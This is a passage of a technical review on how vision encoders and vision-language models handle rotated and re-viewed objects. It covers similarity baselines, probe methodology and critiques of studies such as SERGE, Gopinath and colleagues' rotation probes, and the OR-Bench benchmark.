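|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Encoder B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

Encoder B is much better than encoder A at keeping a turned mug close to the original relative to other objects. A looks more invariant in the first column alone, but it gives almost any two images similar vectors.

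The correction is exact in the example with the shared part. If the individual parts of the mug and its turned copy have cosine similarity r, their full vectors have similarity (9 + r)/10. Subtracting the baseline of 9/10 and dividing by 1/10 leaves r. Real vectors don't split so neatly into shared and individual parts, so the correction is approximate for them.

The different object used as a baseline should undergo the same transformation as the copy. Rotation might move every vector in a common direction, for example because the encoder represents the picture's tilt. Comparing an upright mug with a turned mug and an upright stapler would then make the effect of the tilt look like a loss of identity. SERGE's non-matching pairs already combine one character with a rotated copy of another, so computing the baseline would require no new images.

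An encoder could have a high average corrected score and still confuse particular pairs, such as "N" and "Z", because an "N" turned by 90° looks much like a "Z". For matching, it would also help to know how often an object is closer to its own rotated copy than to the rotated copy of any other object.

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar correction using ordinary distances. It measures how far the vectors for an image's rotated versions lie from their own average, then divides by the average distance between random images. Without the division, the measure would depend on an arbitrary scale. If one part of a network multiplied its features by ten and the next part divided them by ten, the distances would grow tenfold but the network's output would not change. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it ignores vector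 length, but it still needs the random-image baseline.

Normalising by a baseline can reverse a ranking of networks by invariance. Kvinge and colleagues trained ten conventional convolutional networks and ten with rotation equivariance built into their layers. All twenty classified rotated handwritten digits (excluding 9, which resembles an upside-down 6) with over 98% accuracy. By raw cosine similarity, the networks with built-in equivariance were more invariant to 45° rotations. After normalisation by the similarity between random images, the conventional networks were more invariant. They suggest that the networks with built-in equivariance cluster rotated copies of an image more tightly, while the conventional ones spread different images further apart.

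They also found that untrained networks could be far more invariant in their final outputs than trained ones, probably because an untrained network's output barely changes with its input. Their experiments used mostly convolutional networks and no VLM encoders, but measurements on any encoder need a baseline.

### Does the language model lose an invariance the encoder had?

Qiu and colleagues don't mention the similarity between different characters in their paper's text or figure captions, so the high values for Qwen2.5-VL-7B don't establish that its encoder retains an invariance. If different characters are almost as similar, the encoder has kept little of each character's identity for the language model to lose. The paper's conclusion gains real support if the similarity between different characters is much lower.

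Their second argument is that Idefics2 performs poorly even though, by their account, it uses the same SigLIP encoder, frozen. Poor performance despite high encoder similarity would point to the language model. On Balinese characters, for example, Idefics2 accepted 99.6% of the matching pairs and rejected only 0.75% of the non-matching ones. But a model might also answer this way if it received nearly the same vectors for every character, so the missing baseline weakens this argument too. On Braille, Idefics2 accepted 47% of matching pairs and rejected 86% of non-matching ones, so nearly identical vectors cannot fully explain the results for every script.

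Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that the language model leaves information from the encoder unused, because training the language model alone greatly improved its matching of rotated sketches. That information need not be invariant, since a language model could also match rotated pictures from an equivariant code if it learned how the vectors change with rotation. The pooled vectors cannot be perfectly invariant, because Qiu and colleagues could recover the angle of rotation from them with a linear probe.

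### When the vectors move in a regular way

A low similarity can be as misleading as a high one. In the toy code from the first section, (c, cos θ, sin θ), let c be 1 for a particular mug. The mug's vector is (1, 1, 0) when it is upright and (1, −1, 0) when it is upside down. The cosine similarity between these vectors is zero, although c, which encodes the mug's identity, is the same in both and only one sign has changed. A similarity test cannot distinguish this orderly change from a complete scrambling.

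Lenc and Vedaldi developed a test that can, and applied it layer by layer. They believed theirs was the first systematic attempt to measure these properties in trained representations. They worked with AlexNet, an early convolutional network for classifying photographs, and proceeded as follows:

1. Cut the network after one of its five convolutional layers.
2. Feed a transformed image into the first part.
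3. Apply a linear map to the features that come out.
4. Pass the result to the second part, which stays unchanged.
5. Train the map until the network classifies the transformed images as well as possible.

If a simple map restores the accuracy, the transformation has changed that layer's features in a regular way. The map first moves each feature to the position on the image grid where it belongs after the transformation. It then mixes the channels, each of which holds one feature detector's responses across the image. The mixing is the same at every position and for every image, so the map can't store a separate correction for each image.

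The unmodified network misclassified 43% of ordinary photographs. The table gives the percentage it misclassified after each transformation, depending on where the researchers inserted the map:

| Position of the map | Mirrored left to right | Flipped top to bottom | Rescaled | Turned 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44 | 75 | 61 | 75 |
| Layer 1 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 44 |
| Layer 3 | 45 | 46 | 49 | 47 |
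| Layer 5 | 44 | 51 | 50 | 53 |

Rotating the image by 90° caused many more errors when no map was applied. A map applied after the first layer removed nearly all of these extra errors, and one applied after the fifth layer removed most of them. The early layers therefore respond to rotation more regularly than the later ones.

Lenc and Vedaldi's results support their claim that a map brings no benefit for mirroring because the network is already invariant to it. They claim the same for rescaling, but there a map reduced the error from 61% to between 45% and 50%, depending on the layer, so the network can't have been fully invariant to rescaling.

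To measure invariance directly, they looked for channels that a fitted map could leave as they were. They replaced parts of the map with a direct copy of the channel and checked that the network's performance did not deteriorate by more than 5%. The percentages of invariant channels were:

| Layer | Mirrored left to right | Flipped top to bottom | Rescaled | Turned 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 55 | 99 | 44 |
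| 2 | 51 | 18 | 27 | 11 |
| 3 | 62 | 34 | 77 | 31 |
| 4 | 89 | 32 | 98 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.6 | 18 | 98 | 22 |

In the last two layers, nearly all channels were invariant to mirroring and rescaling, but most were not invariant to a 90° turn. The difference probably comes from the training photographs, in which objects face both ways and vary in size but rarely lie on their side. Depth alone did not produce invariance, since the second layer had a smaller share of invariant channels than the first for all four transformations.

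Because the map has already moved the features to their new positions, a channel that detects a mug's handle counts as invariant here if it still responds to the handle in its new place. Comparing the vectors position by position would show a large change in that channel, while averaging over positions could hide the change completely.

The researchers also fitted maps to reproduce the features of the transformed image as closely as possible, without regard to classification. For images flipped top to bottom, these maps reproduced the features more accurately than the maps trained on classification, but from the third layer on they caused many more classification errors. Two feature vectors can therefore be close together and still differ in details that later layers depend on.

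A later layer can also be invariant when an earlier one is not. Kvinge and colleagues give an example in which the transformation swaps two numbers, x and y. The first step of the computation turns (x, y) into (2x, y). The second step turns any pair (a, b) into (a + 2b)/4, which here gives (x + y)/2. Swapping x and y changes the intermediate result but not the final one. Similarly, a VLM could name an inverted mug correctly even if no layer of its vision encoder is invariant.

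The experiments on vision transformers are more relevant here, because current VLMs do not use AlexNet as an encoder and its invariances came from a different architecture and training objective.

### Orientation from layer to layer in vision transformers

Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, traced how several families of vision transformer represent orientation. They used 720 gratings, which are striped patterns that fade towards the edge and a standard tool for studying the visual cortex. The gratings covered every combination of 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four stripe positions. The researchers recorded the average patch vector at nine depths in each encoder.

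Their main measure, the representational similarity score, is the correlation across all pairs of gratings between the dissimilarity of the two vectors (1 minus their cosine similarity) and the difference between the two orientations. A high score means that the more two gratings differ in orientation, the more their vectors tend to differ. A large component shared by all the vectors can raise any single cosine similarity, but it does not by itself raise the score, which depends on how dissimilarity varies across pairs.

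In most encoders, the score rose over the early layers and fell later. In DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, it stayed high until about 60% of the way through the network. In AIMv2, which was trained to predict images and text piece by piece, it dropped sharply after about 10%. MAE, which was trained to fill in missing patches, was the exception, and its score was still rising at the last layer. Larger and smaller versions of the same encoder mostly had nearly identical curves at the same relative depth.

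The deeper layers still encode orientation even though the score falls, so the lower score doesn't show that they are invariant to it. Mohan and colleagues trained a linear regression to recover orientation from the same vectors, and it explained more than 95% of the variation at every depth in every encoder. The score fell because other differences between gratings became more prominent, so orientation accounted for less of the distance between them. The first section's toy code, (c, ε cos θ, ε sin θ), behaves the same way when ε is very small.

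Qwen2.5-VL-7B or SigLIP may still encode the angle even if similarity is high at large angles. To find out whether an encoder is invariant, researchers need to measure both how much its representation vector moves when the image is transformed and what they can recover from that vector.

The team also measured how strongly individual neurons in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, preferred one orientation to others over the course of training. Neurons in the early layers developed preferences soon after training began, while those in the deeper layers gradually lost theirs. Much of the later layers' tolerance to orientation thus seems to come from training.

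Mohan and colleagues tested six frozen encoders on nine tasks, including matching photographs of landmarks. AIMv2, where orientation lost its prominence earliest, tied with SigLIP 2 for the best landmark-matching result (87.5%), and MAE, where orientation stayed prominent to the end, had the worst (37.5%). AIMv2 came last at depth estimation and object detection. These results fit the idea that less emphasis on orientation helps with matching but not with locating things, though the six encoders also differ in their training data and objectives.

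Gratings have no object identity, so these experiments cannot show whether an encoder recognises the same object at two angles. Turning a grating by 180° also leaves its orientation unchanged, so the score cannot show whether an encoder distinguishes an upright mug from an inverted one. The encoders include OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP and SigLIP 2, from families that VLMs use, but the experiments tested them as stand-alone models. Later training as part of a VLM could change their layers.

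### Searching for changes that a unit ignores

In all these tests, the researcher chooses the transformation. A network may tolerate quite different changes that rotating or rescaling an image would not reveal. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze to search for the changes that a unit ignores.

Their targets are mostly the output units of an image classifier, such as the unit for "cup". The search starts with a reference image that strongly activates the unit. A generator produces new images from lists of 4,096 numbers. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly adjusts these lists to make the new image as different as possible from the reference, either in its pixels or at a chosen intermediate layer, while keeping the unit's activation as close as possible to its original value.

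The researchers applied the method to 77 output units of ResNet50, a convolutional network, after adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool with small changes to an image. When the search maximised the difference in pixels, the resulting images had an average pixel distance of 271 from the reference, more than the distance between two typical photographs, but the units' activation dropped by only 34%. Reversing the two goals produced images at a distance of only 72 that suppressed the activation entirely. Pixel distance is therefore a poor predictor of how a unit will respond.

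Rotating, shifting or rescaling the reference produced smaller pixel differences than the search did, but the most extreme of these changes reduced activation much more. This is expected, because the search selected images that preserve activation. The limited tolerance of the "cup" unit and others like it to the standard transformations is more informative. The reference images were synthesized to excite the unit as much as possible, so almost any change would lower the response, but the same pattern held when the starting images were natural photographs.

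Which changes the units tolerated depended on the stage at which the search maximised the difference. At the pixel stage they were mostly changes in brightness and contrast, and at a middle layer they were changes in texture and color. At a deep layer they included a different viewpoint or several copies of the object. This suggests that the network becomes tolerant of different properties at different depths, though the names for these changes are the researchers' own descriptions of complex images.

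An image may leave a unit's activation intact yet look nothing like the object to a person. Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. For the adversarially trained network, people recognised the images best when the search worked on pixels and less well when it worked on deeper layers. For the standard network the order was reversed, and its images were harder to recognise overall. A unit can thus be invariant without helping to recognise cups, because it responds just as strongly to pictures that people wouldn't call cups.

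They repeated the experiment on a vision transformer trained as a classifier. Images from the pixel search were much harder for other networks to recognise than those from the middle and deep layers, which resembled each other. Neither this transformer nor the convolutional networks are VLM encoders, but the method needs only a network's activations, so researchers could apply it to the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For example, they could hold fixed the activation of the unit or group of units that responds to a mug and check whether the images the method finds include mugs seen from behind.

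## What linear probes recover from the vision encoder

A linear probe tests what information can still be recovered from an encoder's vector with a simple formula after an object turns, while cosine similarity measures how far the vector moves. To train a probe, researchers run images through the frozen encoder and pair each resulting vector with a label, such as the object's angle or name. They then fit a weighted sum of the vector's numbers to predict the label, and measure its accuracy on images they left out of the fitting.

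If the label is a category, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and picks the highest. An angle needs a different treatment, because 359° and 1° are nearly the same direction but far apart as numbers. Researchers therefore usually fit two sums, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, and convert the results back to an angle. A common method is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

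Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + α|w|².

Here xᵢ is the vector for image i and yᵢ is its label, for example the sine. The last term penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

### Identity probes and pose probes

An identity probe predicts which object an image shows. To test for invariance, researchers train it on some views of each object and test it on others. If a probe trained to tell mug A from mug B by their front views also succeeds on side views, some direction in the encoder's space separates the two mugs in both views. A pose probe predicts the angle or viewpoint, which tests whether the encoder's output still encodes the transformation.

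Both probes can succeed on the same vectors, as they would on the toy code (c, cos θ, sin θ). An accurate pose probe therefore shows that the vector as a whole is not perfectly invariant, though part of it may still be.

An identity probe trained on images of each mug from all sides can learn to ignore the numbers that change with the view. If a probe trained only on front views still identifies the mugs from the back or side, that is better evidence that the encoder itself, rather than the probe, supplies the invariance.

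### What a high score needs to be compared with

The most important precaution for a pose probe is to test it on objects that were not in its training set. Otherwise it can learn how one particular mug's vector changes with the angle, which may not help with any other mug. An identity probe needs the same objects in training and testing, so researchers must instead keep the training and test views well apart.

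Shuffling the training labels checks the evaluation itself. A linear probe with more features than training images can fit almost any training labels, even random ones, but a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance on new images. A higher score might mean that one label is so common that always guessing it works well. Shuffling does not detect test images that are near-copies of training images, because it also breaks the link between the copies' labels.

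Comparing a linear probe on the encoder's activations with one on the raw pixels shows whether the encoder has made information such as rotation angle easier to read. The pixels of a rotated picture already contain the angle, and for a simple enough set of images, a weighted sum of pixels may recover it.

The last control is an encoder with random, untrained weights. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth quantity that the input determines. High probe accuracy may therefore reflect the number of features rather than anything the encoder learned.

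They demonstrated this in a simulation with two hidden quantities. A fixed formula turned these into 256 random cosine waves, which passed through a small two-layer network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities from an untrained network about as well as from a trained one. Photographs vary in far more than two ways, so an untrained vision transformer may do worse. But encoder layers often have about a thousand units, so it is worth comparing probes on trained and untrained encoders.

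Kutluozen and colleagues also recommend fitting the regression in reverse, to predict the encoder's vector from the hidden quantities. The share of the vector's variation that this explains measures how prominent those quantities are. With 1,024 units, the share was 99% for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% for one trained without it and about 20% for an untrained one, although an ordinary probe worked almost perfectly on all three. In six pretrained vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, they found that the probed quantities were more prominent than in random features but fell well short of dominating the representation.

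### Rotation recovered to within three degrees

Gopinath and colleagues used a pose probe to test a popular explanation for VLMs' trouble with orientation. Other researchers had suggested that encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP discard orientation because their training only matches images with text. If so, no probe should be able to recover the angle.

They took the encoder outputs of four VLMs: LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 (both CLIP), LLaVA-OneVision (SigLIP) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they rotated six photographs in 1° steps, producing 180 images per photograph. They also made three sets in which they rotated only the objects, such as a koala on a beach, and not the background. For the LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6 encoders, they pasted a round picture of a dog, lizard or train onto an upright background and rotated the picture through 360°.

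Gopinath and colleagues fitted ridge regressions to predict the sine and cosine of the orientation angle, using 80% of the images in each set and testing on the rest. The mean error was below 3° in every set. For whole photographs, it ranged from 0.4° to 2.3° with LLaVA-OneVision and from 1.3° to 2.9° with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the pasted pictures, it ranged from 0.4° to 2.1°. They conclude that the encoders preserve orientation accurately and that the VLMs' failures must have another cause.

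The train-test split does not support a conclusion this strong. Each probe was trained and tested on images of a single scene rotated in 1° steps, so a test image at 57° usually had near-copies at 56° and 58° in the training set. With a random 80:20 split, at least one of a test image's two immediate neighbours is in the training set 96% of the time, so reporting the angle of the training image closest in angle would give an average error of about 1.04°. The reported errors are of the same order. Raw pixels would probably be enough to find the neighbour, because two pictures of the same scene 1° apart are nearly identical.

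Ridge regression can work in much the same way. Gopinath and colleagues didn't average the patch vectors but joined them end to end, which gave LLaVA-OneVision 4 × 729 × 1,152 features, or about 3.4 million. A set of 180 images leaves 144 for training. With so few examples, the best weights are always a combination of the training vectors, w = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new image x is

w · x + b = Σᵢ aᵢ(xᵢ · x) + b.

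The probe compares the new image with each of the 144 training images and combines the results. It can estimate an orientation of 57° from the new image's resemblance to the training images at 56° and 58°, even if the encoder has no general code for orientation.

The smallest pasted dog was 18 pixels across, about the width of one CLIP patch, on a background 500 pixels wide. Turning it by 1° moved its edge by less than a sixth of a pixel. Yet the probe's mean error for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.67°, compared with 1.41° when the dog was 272 pixels across. The probe can hardly depend on recognising which way up the dog is. It more likely uses tiny but perfectly repeatable changes in the vector, which is easy when nothing else in the image varies.

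The supplement contains the closest thing to a test on different images, in which the researchers placed the same dog, lizard or train on artificial backgrounds and varied what they rotated. The table combines the results for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6. Random guessing would give an error of 90°.

| What turned in training | What turned in testing | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Object, on the same background | 0.6° to 2.2° |
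| Object | Background | 60° to 92° |
| Object | Object and background | 78° to 97° |
| Object and background, with a grid or chessboard | Object and background, with parallel lines | 1.3° to 3.9° |
| Background, with a grid | Background, with parallel lines | 22° to 116° |

The probe trained on images in which only the object rotated failed almost completely when the background rotated too. Gopinath and colleagues infer that reading the object's orientation depends on an upright background. However, the probe assigns weights to every patch of the image and was not trained to ignore changes in the background, so a better-trained probe might still recover the object's angle from the same vectors.

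Training the probe on images in which both the dog and the background turned reduced its error on a different background to 4° or less. This shows some transfer, but the training and test images contained the same dog, so the probe could have learned how that dog looks at each angle. When only the background turned, the dog provided no information about the angle, and transfer from the grid to parallel lines was poor.

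These experiments rule out a perfectly invariant encoder, because no probe could recover the angle from such an encoder's vectors, even for a single familiar scene. But each scene's vectors might still change with rotation in their own way, in which case a language model could not learn one rule for reading orientation and apply it to a new photograph. Training the probe on five of the six photographs and testing it on the sixth would be a fairer test and would need no new images. Gopinath and colleagues don't report such a test, or controls with raw pixels, shuffled labels or an untrained encoder.

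### Angles of characters from unseen scripts

Qiu and colleagues came closer to this in SERGE by training a pose probe on some Omniglot scripts and testing it on others. The probe received the pooled vectors of an upright character and its rotated copy, joined end to end, and chose among nine angles from 10° to 90°. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and kept the test scripts out of training. These are the percentages of correct answers, where chance is 11.1%:

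| Encoder | 10° | 40° | 50° | 90° | All nine angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 86.5 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 100 | 78.3 |
| CLIP | 91.3 | 69.8 | 68.1 | 99.1 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.3 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 99.8 | 83.3 |
| DINOv2 | 98.0 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 99.7 | 93.3 |

The probe had never seen the test characters at any angle, so matching them to near-copies in its training data cannot explain these scores. The encoders' outputs must therefore change in a similar way when different characters rotate. The Qwen vector probably comes from after the connector, so the angle seems to be recoverable after that step as well.

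The probe scores highest on DINOv2, whose similarity falls fastest as a character turns, and lowest on SigLIP, whose similarity stays relatively high. This pattern would be expected if larger changes in the vector made the angle easier to read, but four encoders with different training and vector lengths are weak evidence for a general rule. Even from SigLIP's vectors, the probe identified the angle more than 75% of the time.

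The probe may not compare the two pictures at all. A linear classifier on joined vectors u and v computes a score for each angle of the form

score = p · u + q · v + b,

so it adds something it reads from the first picture to something it reads from the second. Since the first character was always upright, the second vector alone may be enough, for example if handwriting has typical stroke directions that become tilted when the character turns. Running the probe on the second vector alone would show how much the first contributes.

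Accuracy was also suspiciously high at 90°. Being at the end of the range, with only one neighbouring angle to confuse it with, does not fully explain this, because the same is true of 10°, where every encoder did worse. The other eight angles also require interpolation, which may slightly blur or roughen the strokes, so the probe might detect 90° by its undamaged strokes. Applying the probe to raw pixels or to an untrained encoder would help to show how much of its performance depends on these effects of interpolation.

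### Viewing direction from new camera positions

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) shows that, for changes of viewpoint, it matters a great deal whether the test views lie between the training views or outside their range. Ding tested four image generators and four encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE), all frozen. The images are computer-generated scenes with a red and a blue ball on a checkered floor. As the camera moves around the scene, the software adjusts the camera's aim and zoom to keep the balls' centres at the same two pixels. A probe therefore can't read the viewing direction from the balls' positions in the image, but the balls' apparent sizes, shading and shadows still change, as does the appearance of the floor.

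The probe received the average vector of a small square in the middle of each ball and predicted the sine and cosine of the viewing direction. Ding trained it on 33 scenes with the camera moving along circular paths, used seven more to choose the layer and settings, and tested it on eight new scenes with elliptical paths. Some positions on the ellipses were close to the training cameras, and others were well outside the region those cameras covered.

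For comparison, Ding fitted a probe to each encoder's input, before the first layer. A small neural network also predicted the direction from measurements of the balls and their shadows. The table shows mean errors, and random guessing would again give 90°:

| | Input, near training cameras | Best layer, near training cameras | Best layer, outside their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16.2° | 2.6° | 8.0° |
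| SigLIP | 19.3° | 3.0° | 7.5° |
| DINOv2 | 20.0° | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| MAE | 10.7° | 2.1° | 6.2° |
| Measurements of balls and shadows | | 2.4° | 63.4° |

Near the training cameras, a handful of measurements predicted the direction as well as probes on any encoder, so an error of 2° or 3° there shows no more than sensitivity to size and shadow. Outside the range of the training cameras, the measurements became nearly useless, but the encoder probes remained accurate to within 8°. The encoders must therefore represent the direction in a form that continues regularly beyond the training views, at least in these scenes. The comparison with the input shows that the encoder's layers make the direction much easier for a probe to read.

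Ding also fitted a regression in the reverse direction, as Kutluozen and colleagues recommend. Let d be the difference between the vectors of the two balls, after subtracting its average over a camera path, and let φ be the viewing direction. The model is

d ≈ W (cos φ, sin φ),

with the same matrix W for all scenes. If it fits, the vectors of every scene trace roughly the same ellipse in a single plane as the camera circles. This is a form of equivariance. In new scenes the model explained 69% of the variation for DINOv2, 54% for CLIP, 53% for MAE and 41% for SigLIP. The remaining variation also depends on the view but does not follow this simple pattern.

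These clean results depend on the balls, which look much the same from every side. When Ding replaced them with cylinders, or with cubes lined up with the pair, the DINOv2 probe no longer worked outside the range of the training cameras. The visible top of a cylinder is a useful clue to the viewing direction, but its appearance also changes with camera height, and every test position outside the range was at an unfamiliar height. So these experiments cannot separate the effect of the new height from that of the new position.

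With scans of real household objects, no model had a plane shared by all scenes. A probe trained on a single pair of objects could read the direction to within a few degrees near the training cameras, but it failed outside their range. Leibo and colleagues' account of rotation in depth would predict this kind of result for objects of different shapes. But with only 33 training scenes, the probe may have had too few objects to learn a more general rule.

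### Recognising an object from an unseen side

A pose probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the encoder can recognise the same object from a new viewpoint. Probe3D, an earlier benchmark that Ding cites, compares vision models on consistency between views, as well as on depth and surface orientation.

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) is closer in design to an identity probe. It uses MVImgNet, a collection of objects photographed from many sides. The method stores labelled patch vectors from some views in a memory bank, then finds the object in a view from an unseen angle by looking up similar patches and transferring their labels. The encoder stays frozen, so success depends on whether the object's patch vectors still resemble the stored ones after the camera has moved.

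DINO-family encoders, which learn from images without labels or captions, tolerated new viewpoints better than encoders trained with text or with mixed kinds of supervision. A larger memory bank helped the weaker encoders most. Every encoder lost some performance as the viewpoint changed. These results are evidence of partial invariance, but separating an object from its background is easier than matching in the sense used here. A patch of a mug seen from behind only has to resemble mug patches more than table patches, so the method can succeed without distinguishing one mug from another.

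A stricter identity probe would have to distinguish between several similar mugs. Wang and colleagues' turntable photographs could be used for this, but if the views were split at random, nearly every test view would have a neighbour only 5° away in the training set, which was the problem with Gopinath and colleagues' experiment. Training on views near the front and testing on the sides and back would avoid this, as Ding's experiment did for viewing direction.

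### Telling a turned object from its mirror image

Mason and colleagues tested matching with pairs of images. The second image showed either the same object from another angle or its mirror image, a version of the mental rotation task that psychologists have used since the 1970s. The images showed figures made of cubes, strings of three to six characters, or photo-realistic arrangements of fruit on a table. These three kinds of material came in seven variants in total, each with 20,000 pairs.

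They took the average patch vector from every layer of four families of encoder: CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and ViT (here, a transformer trained on category labels). Their non-linear classifier passed both vectors through the same small neural network and used the absolute differences between the two outputs to decide between "turned" and "mirrored". Its success shows that the information is present, but a linear probe might still miss it.

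In most models, accuracy levelled off in the middle layers and fell towards the final ones. The category-trained ViT did worse than the others, which fits the idea that training on labels alone tends to make an encoder discard pose. Accuracy also fell as the angle between the views grew and as other pieces blocked more of the fruit from view. For cube figures rotated freely in depth, only the largest DINOv3 model did better than chance, and only around layers 18 and 19.

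The choice of layer and pooling method can thus determine whether an encoder appears to support matching at all. Using the class token instead of the average patch vector lowered accuracy considerably. A VLM may receive the output of a late layer, where less of the information needed for matching is available than in the middle layers.

CLIP did especially well with character strings, and DINOv3 was about as good. But this version of the task may not require any matching. Letters have a normal handedness, so an encoder that detects mirror writing gives different vectors for normal and mirrored strings whatever they spell, and the classifier could rely on that difference alone. Newly generated cube figures have no normal handedness, so they are a better test of whether an encoder can relate two views of the same shape.

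Mason and colleagues rotated one cube figure through a full circle and plotted its vectors along the two directions in which they varied most. The vectors formed a smooth ring in order of angle in layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, but not in layer 3, where the classifier could not yet solve the task. This difference suggests that equivariance develops with depth, though the evidence comes from a single figure kept at the same tilt.

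MAE failed the mental rotation task at every layer, yet in Ding's experiment a linear probe predicted pose more accurately from MAE than from the other three encoders, both near the training cameras and outside their range. A pose probe can rely on shadows and perspective in one picture, but the mental rotation task requires a representation that relates the shape in one picture to the shape in another. An encoder that preserves pose may therefore be of little use for matching shapes across pictures.

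### From one particular object to its class

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether a probe could predict from the vectors of two patches in a single image whether the patches belong to the same object. If the handle and rim of a mug lie in different patches, an encoder needs some such information to treat them as parts of one object.

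A linear probe is badly suited to questions about sameness. Suppose that it gives each patch of mug A a score of 1 and each patch of mug B a score of 3, then adds the scores of the two patches. Two patches of A give 2, two patches of B give 6, and one of each gives 4. No single cutoff separates the mixed pair from both of the others. The researchers therefore used a quadratic probe, which multiplies features of one patch by features of the other:

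probability of the same object = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b).

Here x and y are the two patch vectors, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices that reduce each vector to fewer dimensions, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Attention also compares tokens by multiplying their features, so a transformer could use the same information directly.

The quadratic probe was trained on photographs of everyday scenes to judge whether two image patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different objects" would be right for 72.6% of the pairs. The probe reached 90.2% accuracy on the best layer of DINOv2-Large, compared with 84.2% for a transformer trained on category labels, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE. It also did better than a probe that first assigned each patch to a class and then compared the classes, so the patch vectors contain more than class labels.

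To test whether the encoder uses this information, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's vector that the probe relied on at layer 18 of DINOv2 and shuffled it among the patches of the same image. The score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 out of 100, even though they retrained the part of the system that draws the outlines. The shuffling may also have damaged other information in the same part of the vectors, and the researchers don't claim to have shown a causal link between this information and performance on such tasks.

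They then followed the probe's judgments through the layers on a composite image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, including parts of the cars and the boat. In the middle layers, it mostly separated the individual objects. In the later layers, it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. A separate test found that a patch's position became harder to read from the deeper layers, which may be one reason the identical cars merged.

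If mugs behave like these cars, a mug would be easier to name from the later layers but harder to match with another view of the same mug. This suggests running identity probes at several depths, with other mugs among the possible answers. The cars' merging comes from a single constructed image, and it isn't evidence of invariance because no car was rotated between pictures.

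## Comparing what is encoded with what the model says

A probe may recover an object's rotation from a VLM's encoder even though the model cannot report it. To find where the failure occurs, researchers compare the scores of the probe and the model on the same images. They can place the probe at the encoder's output, after the connector, or on the last hidden state, which is the vector from which the language model computes the first word of its answer. If the probe's score falls from the encoder to the connector, the connector has lost the information or changed it into a form that the probe cannot read. If the probe does well on the last hidden state but the model answers poorly, the information was present in that state but did not determine the answer.

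A probe's score is only a lower bound on the information in a vector, since a different probe might recover more. A probe may also be more accurate than the model's answers simply because it was trained on the task.

### Eight tasks with turned objects

OR-Bench, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built from turntable photographs, applies this design to rotation in depth. They started with 100 products and removed those that look alike from several sides, such as a round vase, which left 73. From these they made 2,109 questions, using turns of 0°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 90°, 120°, 135°, 150° and 180°. Five people answered 628 of the questions each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the 12 models:

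| Question | Chance | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object rotated? | 50 | 86.0 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 100 |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3 | 41.6 | 40.7 | 53.1 | 88.9 |
| Is it less than, equal to or more than 90°? | 33.3 | 37.4 | 37.0 | 40.3 | 93.3 |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 11.1 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 34.6 | 56.5 |
| What is the angle? (no options) | 11.1 | 23.0 | 25.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
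| Which picture shows the named side? | 33.3 | 56.0 | 65.3 | 75.9 | 100 |
| Which of two pairs shows the larger turn? | 33.3 | 41.6 | 48.6 | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| Which picture shows the object after a stated turn? | 25 | 30.2 | 32.8 | 37.5 | 87.2 |

"Small" means less than 60°, "medium" 60° to 120° and "large" more than 120°. GPT-5.4 had the best average of the 12 models, but it dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

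Most of the models could tell that an object had turned but not how far. To detect a turn, a model needed only to notice whether the two pictures differed, because an unrotated pair was the same photograph twice. Even so, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Cosmos-Reason1-7B scored only 60% to 65% on this task.

OR-Bench tests reporting and related skills. It doesn't test whether a model can recognise a mug from behind or tell it from another mug, because all the pictures in a question show the same object.

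### The same three angles, with or without the image

When asked for the exact angle, the models rarely answered anything but 0°, 90° or 180°. The test used nine angles equally often, so these three were correct only a third of the time. In the multiple-choice version, these three angles made up 91.8% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, 98.4% of InternVL3.5-8B's and 99.6% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, compared with 68.9% of GPT-5.4's. People instead tended to confuse neighbouring angles, such as 30° and 45°.

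Wang and colleagues call this pattern canonical-angle collapse. To test whether it depended on the images, they removed all the visual tokens from the three open models and repeated the questions. Between 97.5% and 100% of the answers still fell on the same three angles, so the preference comes largely from the text.

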